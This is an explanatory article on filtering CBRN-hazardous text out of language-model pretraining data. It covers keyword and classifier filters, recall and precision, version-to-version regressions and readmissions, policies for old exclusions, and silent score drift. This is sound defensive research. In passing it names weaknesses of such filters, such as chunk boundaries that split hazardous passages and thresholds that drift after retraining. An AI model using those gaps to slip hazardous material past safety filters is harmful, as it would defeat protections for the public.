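# Keeping hazard classifiers consistent across versions and rescoring data when hazard definitions change

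## How classifiers keep hazardous text out of training data

A hazard classifier is a rule or model that scores each document for hazardous content, which determines whether the document enters a language model's training data. AI developers use these classifiers to exclude, among other things, text that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The classifier, its settings or the working definition of "hazardous" may change with each new language model, so a document that one version excluded can enter the training data under the next. How this happens depends on what the filter consists of.

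### Pretraining, and why developers filter it

Pretraining is the first stage in building a modern language model and often takes the most computing power and data, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. This also teaches it grammar, facts and ways of reasoning. Post-training, the later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, mostly draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining.

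According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some kinds of training data contribute far more than others to dangerous capabilities. This makes it attractive to leave them out, but the report notes that filtering is expensive, makes errors and can damage the quality of the remaining data. Filtering also seems to work better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) speculates that this is because precise technical facts come from a small subset of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to produce toxic language.

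A developer could instead train the model on everything and remove the dangerous knowledge afterwards, an approach called unlearning, but this has worked poorly. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from the literature that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it. The usual explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues take from earlier work, is that further training tends to suppress abilities superficially and leave them intact, so a little more training brings them back. If the hazardous text is filtered out before training, the model has no suppressed ability to recover. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), who want to go further than filtering in *DETER*, also start from the premise that filtering is harder to reverse than unlearning. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use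 hazardous information when someone put it in the prompt.

If a developer discovers after training that the filter let hazardous text through, the only dependable fix is to correct the data and train the model again, which is expensive.

### One document through the filter

The example below uses an invented transcript of a long university lecture, with invented scores. Most of the lecture is ordinary virology, but one passage falls under the hazard definition. The steps follow the multi-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

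Someone has to define what the filter should catch before it can run. O'Brien and colleagues took their definition from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of exam questions and papers compiled by subject experts. It contains 24,453 papers with "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is harmless in itself but close to what someone building a weapon would need, and 66,360 general biology papers for contrast.

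The filter first checks the lecture against a keyword list. O'Brien and colleagues built the list by having Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, extract specialised terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers and then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept the 6,178 terms for which at least 40% of occurrences were in proxy papers. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes into the training data without further checks. This applies to 91.58% of pretraining documents, and the test takes very little compute because it is a simple string lookup. The lecture contains eleven of the terms, so it goes on to further checks.

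The lecture next goes to the classifier, which O'Brien and colleagues made by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to classifying text, on 198,184 labelled documents. ModernBERT can take in at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so the pipeline splits the lecture into two chunks and scores each between 0 and 1. The first chunk gets 0.004, and the second, which contains the hazardous passage, gets 0.03.

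The pipeline then excludes the document if any chunk scores above the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105, which excludes the whole lecture, including its harmless first half. They also tried 0.5, which would have kept the lecture. Other text has to replace what the filter removes. In the experiment described below, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic drew on a larger initial pool so that their filtered and unfiltered data had the same number of examples. Filtering therefore also slightly changes what other text the model is trained on.

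Excluding a whole document because of a short hazardous passage also discards its harmless text. Rathi and Radford instead score individual tokens, filter out the hazardous ones and keep the rest. In their tests, this weakened the model's hazardous knowledge as much as document filtering did, with less harm to its knowledge of related subjects.

### Recall and precision

A classifier's performance can be measured by its recall, the share of hazardous documents that it excludes, and its precision, the share of excluded documents that are hazardous. Suppose a corpus contains 100 hazardous documents, and the classifier excludes 150 documents, 90 of which are hazardous. Its recall is 90/100, or 90%, because it missed 10 hazardous documents, and its precision is 90/150, or 60%, because it also excluded 60 harmless ones.

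Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. If the classifier now excludes 400 documents, including 98 of the 100 hazardous ones, recall rises to 98% and precision drops to 24.5%. Researchers often combine the two measures into the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high. The F1 score is 0.72 at the original threshold and 0.39 at the lower one. A developer who cares much more about leaks than about lost text might still prefer the lower threshold.

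Precision also depends on how rare the hazard is. If the corpus held 10 hazardous documents instead of 100, the first classifier, unchanged, would catch 9 of them and still throw out about 60 harmless ones, so its precision would fall from 60% to about 13%. An audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) shows how low precision can be on web text. The audited classifier sorts documents into six levels of severity. Of 975 documents it had put in the top level, the auditors confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. Typical mistakes were domain-registration records, spam, safety data sheets and source code.

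That audit measured precision but did not count the misses below its cut-off. Audits tend to do this because precision is much easier to check than recall. Precision can be measured by reading a sample of what the filter flagged, but measuring recall requires finding the hazardous documents that the filter let through. In the first example, those are 10 among 9,850, so a random sample of 500 retained documents would contain about 0.5 of them on average. On a labelled test set, O'Brien and colleagues report 98% recall for their keyword list, with precision of 58% on scientific papers and 44% once they added web documents. They did not measure recall or precision on the corpus they filtered, because labelling enough of it was too much work. Instead, they infer that recall was sufficient from how little hazardous knowledge the finished models showed.

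### Deep Ignorance: the same model with and without the text

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (a research group that builds open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models had the same architecture and settings but different training data. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more in a final phase, called annealing, with a larger share of scientific and instructional material.

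The strong filter uses only the keyword list and removes any document with at least two listed terms, without further review. It removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. Only the weaker variants use the ModernBERT classifier, which is meant to keep harmless documents that the keyword list flagged. The weak filter uses the list alone in pretraining and adds the classifier in annealing, where the two together removed 4.96% of documents. Adding the classifier therefore makes the filtering more permissive, with fewer false alarms but more misses.

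O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with the biology questions in WMDP. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest option scores 46%. They therefore removed 405 questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a "cloze" version of 1,076 questions, in which the model is never shown the options side by side and its answer is the option it assigns the highest probability. To measure general ability, they used MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and three tests of common sense and reading.

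| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, cloze | MMLU | Average of the four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Keywords | Keywords (the strong filter) | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier (the weak filter) | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
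| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

Every filtered model scores at or near chance on the cloze questions but keeps between half and two thirds of the unfiltered model's margin over chance on multiple choice, perhaps partly because some questions that can be answered with test-taking tricks remained after pruning. General ability barely changes. The strong filter lowers the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the apparent gain under the weak filter comes almost entirely from a single reading test, so it is not strong evidence of improvement.

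The filters achieved this despite making many mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues found that the weak filter had removed an encyclopedia entry on a 2020 college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news item on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. Because a model can lose so much harmless text with little loss in performance, EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* concludes that filtering too little is a more common worry than filtering too much. That seems fair for this corpus and these tests, but the tests would not show the loss of a small specialty they didn't cover.

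### Anthropic's experiment: the best classifier on paper did worse in use

Also in August 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues) described a similar experiment with a wider target, CBRN weapons as a whole. Part of its hazard definition was a "constitution", a written statement of the content to flag.

They compared six ways of scoring a document. The first used a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. The second prompted a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the constitution (they also tried a version of the text with a different emphasis). Two more used a "canary" model that had been exposed to hazardous documents, either through fine-tuning or through examples in its prompt. If the canary predicts a document much better than an ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the hazardous ones. The last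 two methods needed little compute. One was a simple statistical classifier over word pairs, and the other counted hazardous names from a list.

Ranking these methods required labelled documents, and none were available, so two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated them. The standard version wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. On this synthetic set, the prompted Claude had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. Running Claude over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the small model did the scanning, either alone or combined with the list of names or a second check by the prompted Claude.

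Chen and colleagues then trained models on the filtered data, and the ranking changed. Adding the list of names to the filter brought no consistent benefit. Adding the prompted Claude, which had scored best on the synthetic set, made the filter so much worse that the model's hazardous knowledge was slightly higher than with no filtering. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that labelled examples convey what counts as harmful better than a written instruction can. High scores on a convenient test set predicted little about the training results, and the same problem arises when replacing an old classifier with one that scores better.

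Chen and colleagues chose to filter with the small fine-tuned model alone, at a threshold of 0.939. At what they call a medium model size, this filter lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points), where chance is 25%. The drop of 2.9 points is real but modest. They describe it as a 33% reduction because they measure the margin over chance, which shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant loss on general knowledge, prose or code.

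### Proxies and small models

Little of the public evidence comes from testing weapons knowledge in the largest models. O'Brien and colleagues studied proxy biology at 6.9 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions that test factual recall, which is quite different from the ability to do harm. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and say they lacked the resources to train models big enough to show dangerous capabilities. Glarou and Jaggi also worked with medical text, at around a billion parameters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, which is encouraging, but their largest models were far smaller than commercial ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes whether such findings carry over to protein models as an open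 question.

Commercial developers have published few details about their filtering. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that some developers reported filtering for safety but none described the method, the amount of data removed or the measured effect. One of its examples was OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), whose only sentence on the subject states that OpenAI filtered the data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, "by reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o". That sentence is useful evidence on consistency between versions because it shows a developer applying an old filter to a new model.

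### What can change between two training runs

Six parts of the process can differ from one run to the next.

- The hazard definition. A developer may add a category or rewrite the constitution. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes filters for sexual content and personal data and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future.
- The labels. The written definition can stay the same while the examples under it change. Part of the labels in *Deep Ignorance* came from Llama 3.3 70B, under a prompt that told it to mark borderline text as hazardous and to lean the same way on technical text about COVID. Drop that instruction, or hand the job to another model, and a different classifier comes out.
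- The base model. O'Brien and colleagues tried two older models before they settled on ModernBERT, which did better. A successor will one day do better still, and it will not make the same mistakes.
- The threshold. Someone can edit the number. The number can also stay put while a retrained classifier spreads its scores differently. The thresholds of 0.0105 and 0.939 in the two experiments share no common scale, and each means something only for the classifier that goes with it.
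- The text processing. This covers how the pipeline cuts documents into chunks, strips formatting and handles duplicates. If a new chunk boundary falls in the middle of a hazardous passage, both halves may score below the threshold.
- The corpus. OpenAI kept its filters and changed the data under them. New documents bring new vocabulary, which an old keyword list lacks, and new kinds of text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on English only and suspect that translation exercises set off some of its false alarms.

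A developer would know that the hazard definition had changed, the base model was new or the corpus had grown, because someone has to order each of those changes. The developer would still have to check which documents were classified differently as a result. An edited threshold is visible to anyone who opens the settings file. New labels under an old definition, a small change in text processing and a shift in scores under an unchanged threshold are likely to go unnoticed, because the pipeline still runs, the model trains and the general benchmarks look normal.

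The total share of excluded text is the only figure a developer is likely to see anyway, but it is far too coarse to reveal small changes in which documents are excluded. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filter excluded 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents, or more than 34 million. If the next run let ten thousand of those back in, the share would fall by only about 0.002 percentage points. If it also excluded ten thousand harmless documents in their place, the share would not change at all.

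## What counts as a regression, and whether old exclusions should bind

A developer who replaces a classifier has to compare the two versions document by document, because the total share of excluded text does not show which documents are newly excluded or newly included. Researchers who update image classifiers make this comparison with the negative flip rate, the share of items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The measure can be adapted to data filtering. Whether a high rate is a regression depends on what data the next model is trained on. The answer also affects how far a developer should respect the exclusions of retired classifiers.

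### Negative flips

In software, a regression is something that gets worse after an update, and an update that improves a product on average can still cause one. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, give the example of a photo manager whose new version makes fewer mistakes overall but mislabels old pictures that the previous version had labelled correctly. They call each such case a negative flip. For N test cases, the negative flip rate (NFR) is

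NFR = (1/N) × Σ 1(ŷ_old = y and ŷ_new ≠ y)

where y is the true label of a case, ŷ_old and ŷ_new are the answers of the two classifiers, and 1(...) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. A positive flip is the opposite, a mistake that the new classifier corrects.

A lower error rate does not guarantee a low NFR. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, a widely used image classifier, that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If those disagreements split evenly, replacing one copy with the other gives an NFR of 5.2% and no gain in accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with ResNet-152 produced an NFR of about 3%. A new model that reproduced all of the old model's outputs would have an NFR of zero, but it would also repeat all of the old model's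 mistakes.

Some training methods reduce negative flips, but eliminating them is not a realistic target for a retrained classifier. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) reports that this is infeasible even between successive passes of a single model over a small dataset.

Published regression rates are not always comparable because they use different denominators. Yan and colleagues divide by all test cases. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide only by the cases the old model got right, which gives a higher figure for the same flips.

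### Readmissions, releases and total disagreement

A hazard filter either admits or excludes each document, so a changed decision is either a readmission (the new version admits a document the old one excluded) or a new exclusion. Either can be right or wrong. Readmitting a harmless document is a positive flip because it corrects a false alarm, while readmitting a hazardous one is a negative flip.

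A hypothetical corpus has 10 million documents, 100,000 of them hazardous. The old classifier excludes 95% of the hazardous documents and the new one excludes 96%. Each also wrongly excludes 1% of the harmless documents, and the two classifiers' errors are independent.

| | Both exclude | Old excludes, new admits | Old admits, new excludes | Both admit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous (100,000) | 91,200 | 3,800 | 4,800 | 200 |
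| Harmless (9,900,000) | 990 | 98,010 | 98,010 | 9,702,990 |

The NFR, as Yan and colleagues define it, counts both the 3,800 hazardous readmissions and the 98,010 harmless documents that the new version wrongly excludes, and comes to 1.02%. False alarms make up 96% of that figure. If the new classifier instead had half as many false alarms but caught only 92% of the hazardous documents, hazardous readmissions would double to 7,600 while the NFR would drop to 0.57%, so a developer watching only the NFR would think the update had gone better.

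It is therefore better to report two rates:

- The hazardous readmission rate is the number of hazardous documents that the old version excluded and the new one admits, divided by the number of hazardous documents. Here it is 3,800 / 100,000, or 3.8%.
- The rightful release rate is the number of harmless documents that the old version excluded and the new one admits, divided by the number of harmless documents that the old version excluded. Here it is 98,010 / 99,000, or 99%.

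With Sheng and Lu's denominator, the hazardous readmission rate would be 3,800 / 95,000, or 4.0%. That equals the new classifier's overall miss rate, as it must when errors are independent. A lower rate would mean that the two versions tend to miss the same documents.

Neither rate can be calculated from the total disagreement between versions, which researchers call churn. In the example, the two classifiers disagree on 204,620 documents, or 2.05% of the corpus, and fewer than one in fifty of those are hazardous readmissions. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) shows that accuracy reveals little about churn. A model with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91% may disagree on as little as 1% of cases, if the successor keeps every correct answer and adds some, or as much as 19%, if the two never make a mistake on the same case. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*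 (2021) proves that the upper limit is the sum of the two error rates. Any level between these limits is possible, so measuring churn requires running both classifiers on the same documents.

### One update, two models

The hazardous row of the table alone shows why people can disagree about whether an update is a regression. The old version misses 5,000 of the 100,000 hazardous documents, and the new one misses 4,000. Because the two versions' errors are independent, the old version catches 95% of those 4,000, just as it catches 95% of all hazardous documents. So 3,800 of the new version's misses are documents that the old one kept out.

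Suppose first that the developer trains a new model from scratch, using only the corpus that the new classifier filtered. Its training data contains 4,000 hazardous documents, compared with 5,000 for the previous model, so the update is an improvement by total exposure. An earlier filter would have caught most of the 4,000, but this doesn't affect the new model because it was never trained on the old corpus.

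The main exception concerns severity. If the 3,800 readmitted documents include the most dangerous material in the corpus, and the 4,800 newly excluded ones are borderline cases, the change makes the model worse even though the count has dropped. A developer can rule this out only by examining the documents in both groups.

Now suppose that the developer continues training the existing model, which was trained on the old corpus, on the new one. If both corpora come from the same pool of documents, the model has already trained on the 5,000 hazardous documents that the old version missed, and it now trains on another 3,800 that the new version readmits, for a total of 8,800 different hazardous documents. If the developer had kept the old classifier for the second round, the total would have stayed at 5,000. The new version's better recall barely helps here, because the model has already trained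 on the 4,800 documents that this version newly excludes. For this model the update is a regression, and its size is the number of hazardous readmissions, 3,800.

Assuming independent errors is pessimistic for closely related classifiers. Yan and colleagues also report a relative NFR, which divides the observed rate by the rate that independent errors would produce. Two ResNet-18 networks (a smaller relative of ResNet-152) trained on the same images had a relative NFR of about 30%. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 gave 27%. It rose to 42% when the new network was trained on 1,000 categories and the old one on only 500 of them. With a relative NFR of 30%, the filtering example would have 1,140 hazardous readmissions, and the model trained on both corpora would be exposed to 6,140 hazardous documents.

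Changing the labels, training method and base model all at once could bring the errors closer to independence. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran several toxicity classifiers over the same web text. Profanity Check flagged only 35.8% of the 2,649 sentences that a FastText model flagged. A developer who replaced the FastText model with Profanity Check would readmit about 1,700 of those sentences, although both are meant to detect harmful language. The comparison has no true labels, so it can't show how many of the 1,700 were harmful.

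Some evidence also suggests that counting documents is the wrong approach. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on corpora with different shares of unsafe pictures, such as violence and nudity. With 96,000 unsafe images in a corpus of 7.94 million, 20.6% of the generator's output was unsafe. With the same 96,000 images in a corpus of 1 million, the figure was 26.2%. Doubling the length of training at a fixed share of 0.6%, which doubles cumulative exposure to unsafe images, barely changed the result (18.4% against 18.8%). Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the proportion of unsafe data matters, not the count or the cumulative exposure. The model trained on both text corpora had more hazardous documents in its training data than its predecessor, but also about twice as much text, so its proportion of hazardous text is slightly lower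 and on this view it has not regressed either.

That conclusion probably doesn't carry over to technical knowledge. An image generator can learn to depict violence from any of thousands of roughly interchangeable pictures. If precise technical facts come from a small number of documents, as O'Brien and colleagues suspect, a single readmitted document might contain a fact that none of the other 5,000 did. Rathi and Radford suggest that large enough models might learn dangerous capabilities from the few samples a filter misses, although nobody has yet shown this. Until someone tests the conclusion on text, a developer that continues training an old model should count readmissions as added exposure.

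### Keeping the old classifier

The simplest way to avoid readmissions is to never change the filter. A developer might argue that the last model turned out acceptably safe even though the filter missed some hazardous text, and that an unchanged filter will still exclude every document it excluded before. The developer might add that the next corpus and model are similar enough to the last ones that the filter will be acceptable again.

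The middle step is true by construction if the developer also freezes the threshold and the text processing. This makes the policy attractive when the new corpus is the old one with small additions, or when the developer continues training an existing model. The policy also avoids the work of building and testing a replacement.

The other two steps get weaker with time. As the corpus changes, the old classifier's recall may fall, and the filter's settings would not show it. A larger model may also learn more from the same 5,000 misses than its predecessor did. Freezing the filter ensures that it still excludes everything it excluded before, but it will also keep letting through what it missed.

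The documented case of reusing old filters is OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which used the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. OpenAI's model card omits the filtering method, the amount of text removed, the hazard definition, and the threshold. It also doesn't explain whether OpenAI checked the filters' recall on the new data, whether a newer classifier was available, or why OpenAI reused the old filters. The word "reusing" is also ambiguous, since it could mean an identical pipeline or the same classifier with a different threshold.

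OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. So OpenAI kept the filter but changed the mix of data. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, which had not had the same reduction. The two performed about equally well on general and biology-related benchmarks, and the researchers infer that the reduction had no substantial effect.

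This comparison provides little evidence about the reused filters. It tests the effect of halving whole datasets, and the developer doesn't report whether o4-mini's data went through the same CBRN filters. The two models also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled experiment like the one O'Brien and colleagues ran. The disclosure shows that a large developer considered it reasonable to reuse one model's filter for another, but not whether the filter still worked.

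### Using only the newest classifier

A developer who discards all old decisions is relying on three assumptions:

1. The new classifier is better than the old one on the documents it will actually filter.
2. Once the new classifier has scored a document, the old decision adds no useful information.
3. The next model will learn only from the newly filtered corpus.

If all three hold, the policy is hard to fault. The model trained from scratch has 1,000 fewer hazardous documents in its training data than its predecessor, the developer maintains only one filter, and harmless text that the old version wrongly excluded becomes available for training again.

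The first assumption is harder to establish than it looks. In Anthropic's experiment, Chen and colleagues found that adding the scoring method that did best on a synthetic test set made the filter worse. So an apparent gain from 95% to 96% recall could easily be a loss on real documents.

Rathi and Radford's work suggests that such small differences matter. They randomly flipped some of the labels from their best medical-text classifier and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The first small increases in error made filtering much less effective, and further increases had less and less effect. They measured each filter's effect as a compute slowdown, which is how many times more compute a model needs on filtered data than on unfiltered data to predict medical text equally well. With their best filters, the slowdown reached about 7,000 for their largest model,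 which had 1.8 billion parameters. Even without added noise, the classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. By their formula, flipping 5% of the labels would raise this to about 15%.

This finding is as much a reason not to freeze an old classifier as it is not to rush to a new one, because a small gain or loss in accuracy with the new version may affect the model more than the recall figures suggest. But Rathi and Radford flipped labels in both directions, so their result doesn't separate the effect of misses from that of false alarms. The errors they introduced were also random, whereas a real classifier tends to fail repeatedly on the same kind of document, which could leave one topic almost unfiltered.

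The second assumption is false in the worked example. Of the 101,810 documents that the old version excluded and the new one admits, 3,800 (3.7%) are hazardous, compared with 200 (0.002%) of the roughly 9.7 million that both versions admit. A document that the new version admits is about 1,800 times as likely to be hazardous if the old one excluded it. The ratio would be smaller if the two versions' errors overlapped, but the old decision would still be useful unless the new version already accounted for everything the old one detected.

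But more than 96% of those 101,810 documents are harmless, and the new classifier correctly releases them. Judging the two remaining policies requires both facts.

### Excluding whatever any version excluded

Some developers may prefer to let exclusions accumulate, so that a document stays out if any version has excluded it. They may reason that including a hazardous document in the training data is much worse than leaving out a harmless one. If each version also catches hazardous documents that the others miss, the combined filter catches more than any single version. In the example, the old and new versions together miss only 200 hazardous documents, while the new one alone misses 4,000.

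A developer can make old exclusions binding in two ways. It can keep a list of excluded documents, which takes little compute but doesn't cover documents that the old versions never scored, and may miss copies with slightly different text. Or it can run every old classifier on every new corpus, which covers new documents but takes more compute with each version.

The main objection is that false positives accumulate as well. If five versions each wrongly exclude 1% of harmless text, and their errors are independent, together they exclude 4.9% of it (1 − 0.99⁵). Ten versions would exclude 9.6%. If the errors overlapped completely, the figure would stay at 1% regardless of the number of versions. Real classifiers will fall somewhere in between. Overlap would reduce the benefit too, because versions that make the same mistakes also miss the same hazardous documents.

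If the versions' errors are independent, each added version catches far fewer additional hazardous documents but loses nearly as many harmless ones. Combining the old version with the new one keeps out another 3,800 hazardous documents and loses 98,010 harmless ones, or about 26 harmless documents for each hazardous one. A third version with the same error rates as the new one would keep out 192 more and lose about 97,000, or roughly 500 for each. A fourth would keep out about 8 more and lose about 12,500 for each. A developer who accepts the premise about relative harm might still stop after two or three versions.

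The image experiment by Friedrich and colleagues gives an idea of how much real data is lost when exclusions accumulate. The safety classifier they used to label their training data flagged 1.2% of the images. When they discarded every image that any of four classifiers flagged, they lost 14.7% of the pool. Unsafe output was 16.6% after filtering with one classifier and 13.6% after filtering with all four. The four classifiers were developed separately, so they probably disagreed more than successive versions of one classifier would.

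### What overfiltering costs

How much a developer should mind losing 5% or 15% of its harmless text is partly an empirical question. Rathi and Radford tested it by lowering their medical classifier's threshold in steps, removing more tokens each time, and training models of up to 521 million parameters at each step. More aggressive filtering suppressed medical ability further but also made the models worse at predicting other text.

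They argue that the trade-off becomes more favourable with scale. An aggressive filter removes nearly all of the target material and much of the rest, but a large enough model can learn general skills from what remains. Even a poor classifier can therefore make a good filter if the developer sets the threshold for very high recall and has enough computing power to make up for the loss. Combining several versions, like lowering a threshold, trades precision for recall, but a lower threshold removes the documents that one classifier scores as most suspicious, while a combination adds the particular mistakes of every classifier.

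EleutherAI's view that underfiltering is the more common problem supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues designed their filters to err on the side of removing too much. Their strong filter removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, well above the 4.9% of harmless text that five independent versions would lose, yet it did little harm to general ability. However, they call their view an intuition, and their corpus was large enough to replace what they removed. A developer with little good text in a small field or a minor language cannot replace it as easily.

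Averages can also hide who or what a filter removes. Stranisci and Hardmeier (AAAI-26) applied seven filters to samples of English web pages and counted the named people mentioned in the removed sentences, grouping them by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. All five filters designed to catch harmful language removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, though for one filter the gap was tiny. The gap was larger for a widely used list of obscene words, which removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering for harm makes groups vulnerable to discrimination even less visible in training data.

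These were filters for toxic language, and a CBRN filter would make different mistakes. It might remove news about epidemics, farming advice or the work of public health agencies in countries where infectious disease is common. Nobody seems to have measured this, but the losses would accumulate across versions for any such group of texts. If each version wrongly excluded 1% of harmless text on average but 5% of the text about one region's health services, then after five independent versions the corpus would have lost 4.9% of its harmless text overall and 22.6% of the text about those services. General benchmarks would probably not show these losses.

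The evidence therefore supports accepting quite a lot of overfiltering to prevent leaks, at least for large corpora. It does not support making every exclusion permanent, because then nobody could correct mistakes. For example, the encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament that O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed by mistake would stay out of every later model's training data.

### Releasing old exclusions only after review

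The remaining option is to treat an old exclusion as evidence but not proof. The new classifier's result stands for every document the old one admitted. If the new classifier would admit a document the old one excluded, the document stays out until a reviewer approves it.

This policy follows from the worked example, in which the disputed documents are far more likely to be hazardous than the rest of the admitted text, but most are still harmless. Releasing them automatically would therefore be reckless, and excluding them all forever would be wasteful. The policy also assumes that a reviewer can tell the hazardous documents from the harmless ones better than the two classifiers did, at an acceptable cost. With perfect review, the filter would miss only the 200 hazardous documents that both versions admit, and the developer would recover all 98,010 harmless disputed documents.

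That further premise is the weak point. At two minutes per document, reading 101,810 of them would take about 3,400 hours, or two years of one person's work, and real corpora are much larger than 10 million documents. The reviewers need enough expertise to recognise hazardous material, and the developer has to trust them with it. They will also make mistakes, and if they recognise 90% of the 3,800 hazardous documents, they will release the other 380. Using a language model as the reviewer would be cheaper, but it would be another classifier that needs testing.

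Reviewers could save time by starting with the documents most likely to be harmless and leaving out the doubtful ones. Sheng and Lu studied a related problem in language models, looking for signals that predict which answers will flip from right to wrong after an update, so that a developer could send the risky cases to a human or back to the old model. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, measures of how far the two versions' predictions differed helped most often. No signal was best for every task or every update. Yan and colleagues similarly found that negative flips on images tended to have high uncertainty but did not stand out clearly from other cases.

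A filter developer has an easier task in one respect, since it can run both versions and see every disagreement instead of predicting them. It still has to work out which of the disputed pages are hazardous, and these results give little reason to trust a single score for that. Reviewing by category may be more practical. If a sample of the disputed sports pages contains nothing hazardous, the developer can release them all and spend its experts' time on the technical pages.

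Review is useful even if it's incomplete. The disputed documents make up about 1% of the example corpus, and losing 1% of mostly harmless text would probably do little damage to a large model, so a developer can leave unread documents out by default and release them as reviewers clear them. Documents that nobody ever reads stay out, as they would under permanent exclusion, but anyone who finds a valuable group of documents among the exclusions can have it restored, provided that the developer has kept a record of what each version excluded.

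## Silent drift from changed thresholds and base models

A developer can review disputed documents only after noticing that the filter's decisions have changed. Drift goes unnoticed because the written hazard definition stays the same, and often the threshold does too. Yet the filter excludes different documents, because either the classifier's scores or the text it reads has changed. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free online service for scoring text for toxicity, which its owner retrained without telling every user.

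### Why a score of 0.5 has no fixed meaning

Most classifiers give each document a score between 0 and 1, which looks like a probability. It is one only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that the score matches the actual share of hazardous documents:

P(hazardous | score = s) = s, for every s

For example, half of the documents that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.5 are hazardous. However, a classifier that is calibrated on one collection of documents can be badly wrong on another. Suppose a developer calibrates a classifier on a test set in which a share π₀ of the documents is hazardous, then runs it on a corpus in which the share is π. If the two collections differ only in that share, the true probability behind a score of s is

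p = s(π/π₀) / [s(π/π₀) + (1 − s)(1 − π)/(1 − π₀)]

If a classifier is calibrated on a test set that is half hazardous and then run on a corpus that is 1% hazardous, a score of 0.5 means a 1% probability that a text is hazardous, and a score of 0.9 means 8.3%. Perspective's scores have this problem. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the service, normalises the scores against a set that is half toxic, which resembles no real corpus.

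The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was trained on data that was 34% hazardous. In use, it scores only text that the keyword list has flagged, and Llama 3.3 70B labelled just 11% of about 75,000 flagged web pages hazardous. Even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated on its training data, a score of 0.5 on one of those pages would mean only about a 20% probability that the page is hazardous.

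Retraining can also change the scores without changing how they rank documents. If every new score is the square of the old one, the ranking stays the same, but a document that used to score 0.6 now scores 0.36 and is no longer flagged at a threshold of 0.5. A new base model, a different mix of labels or a longer training run could each cause this.

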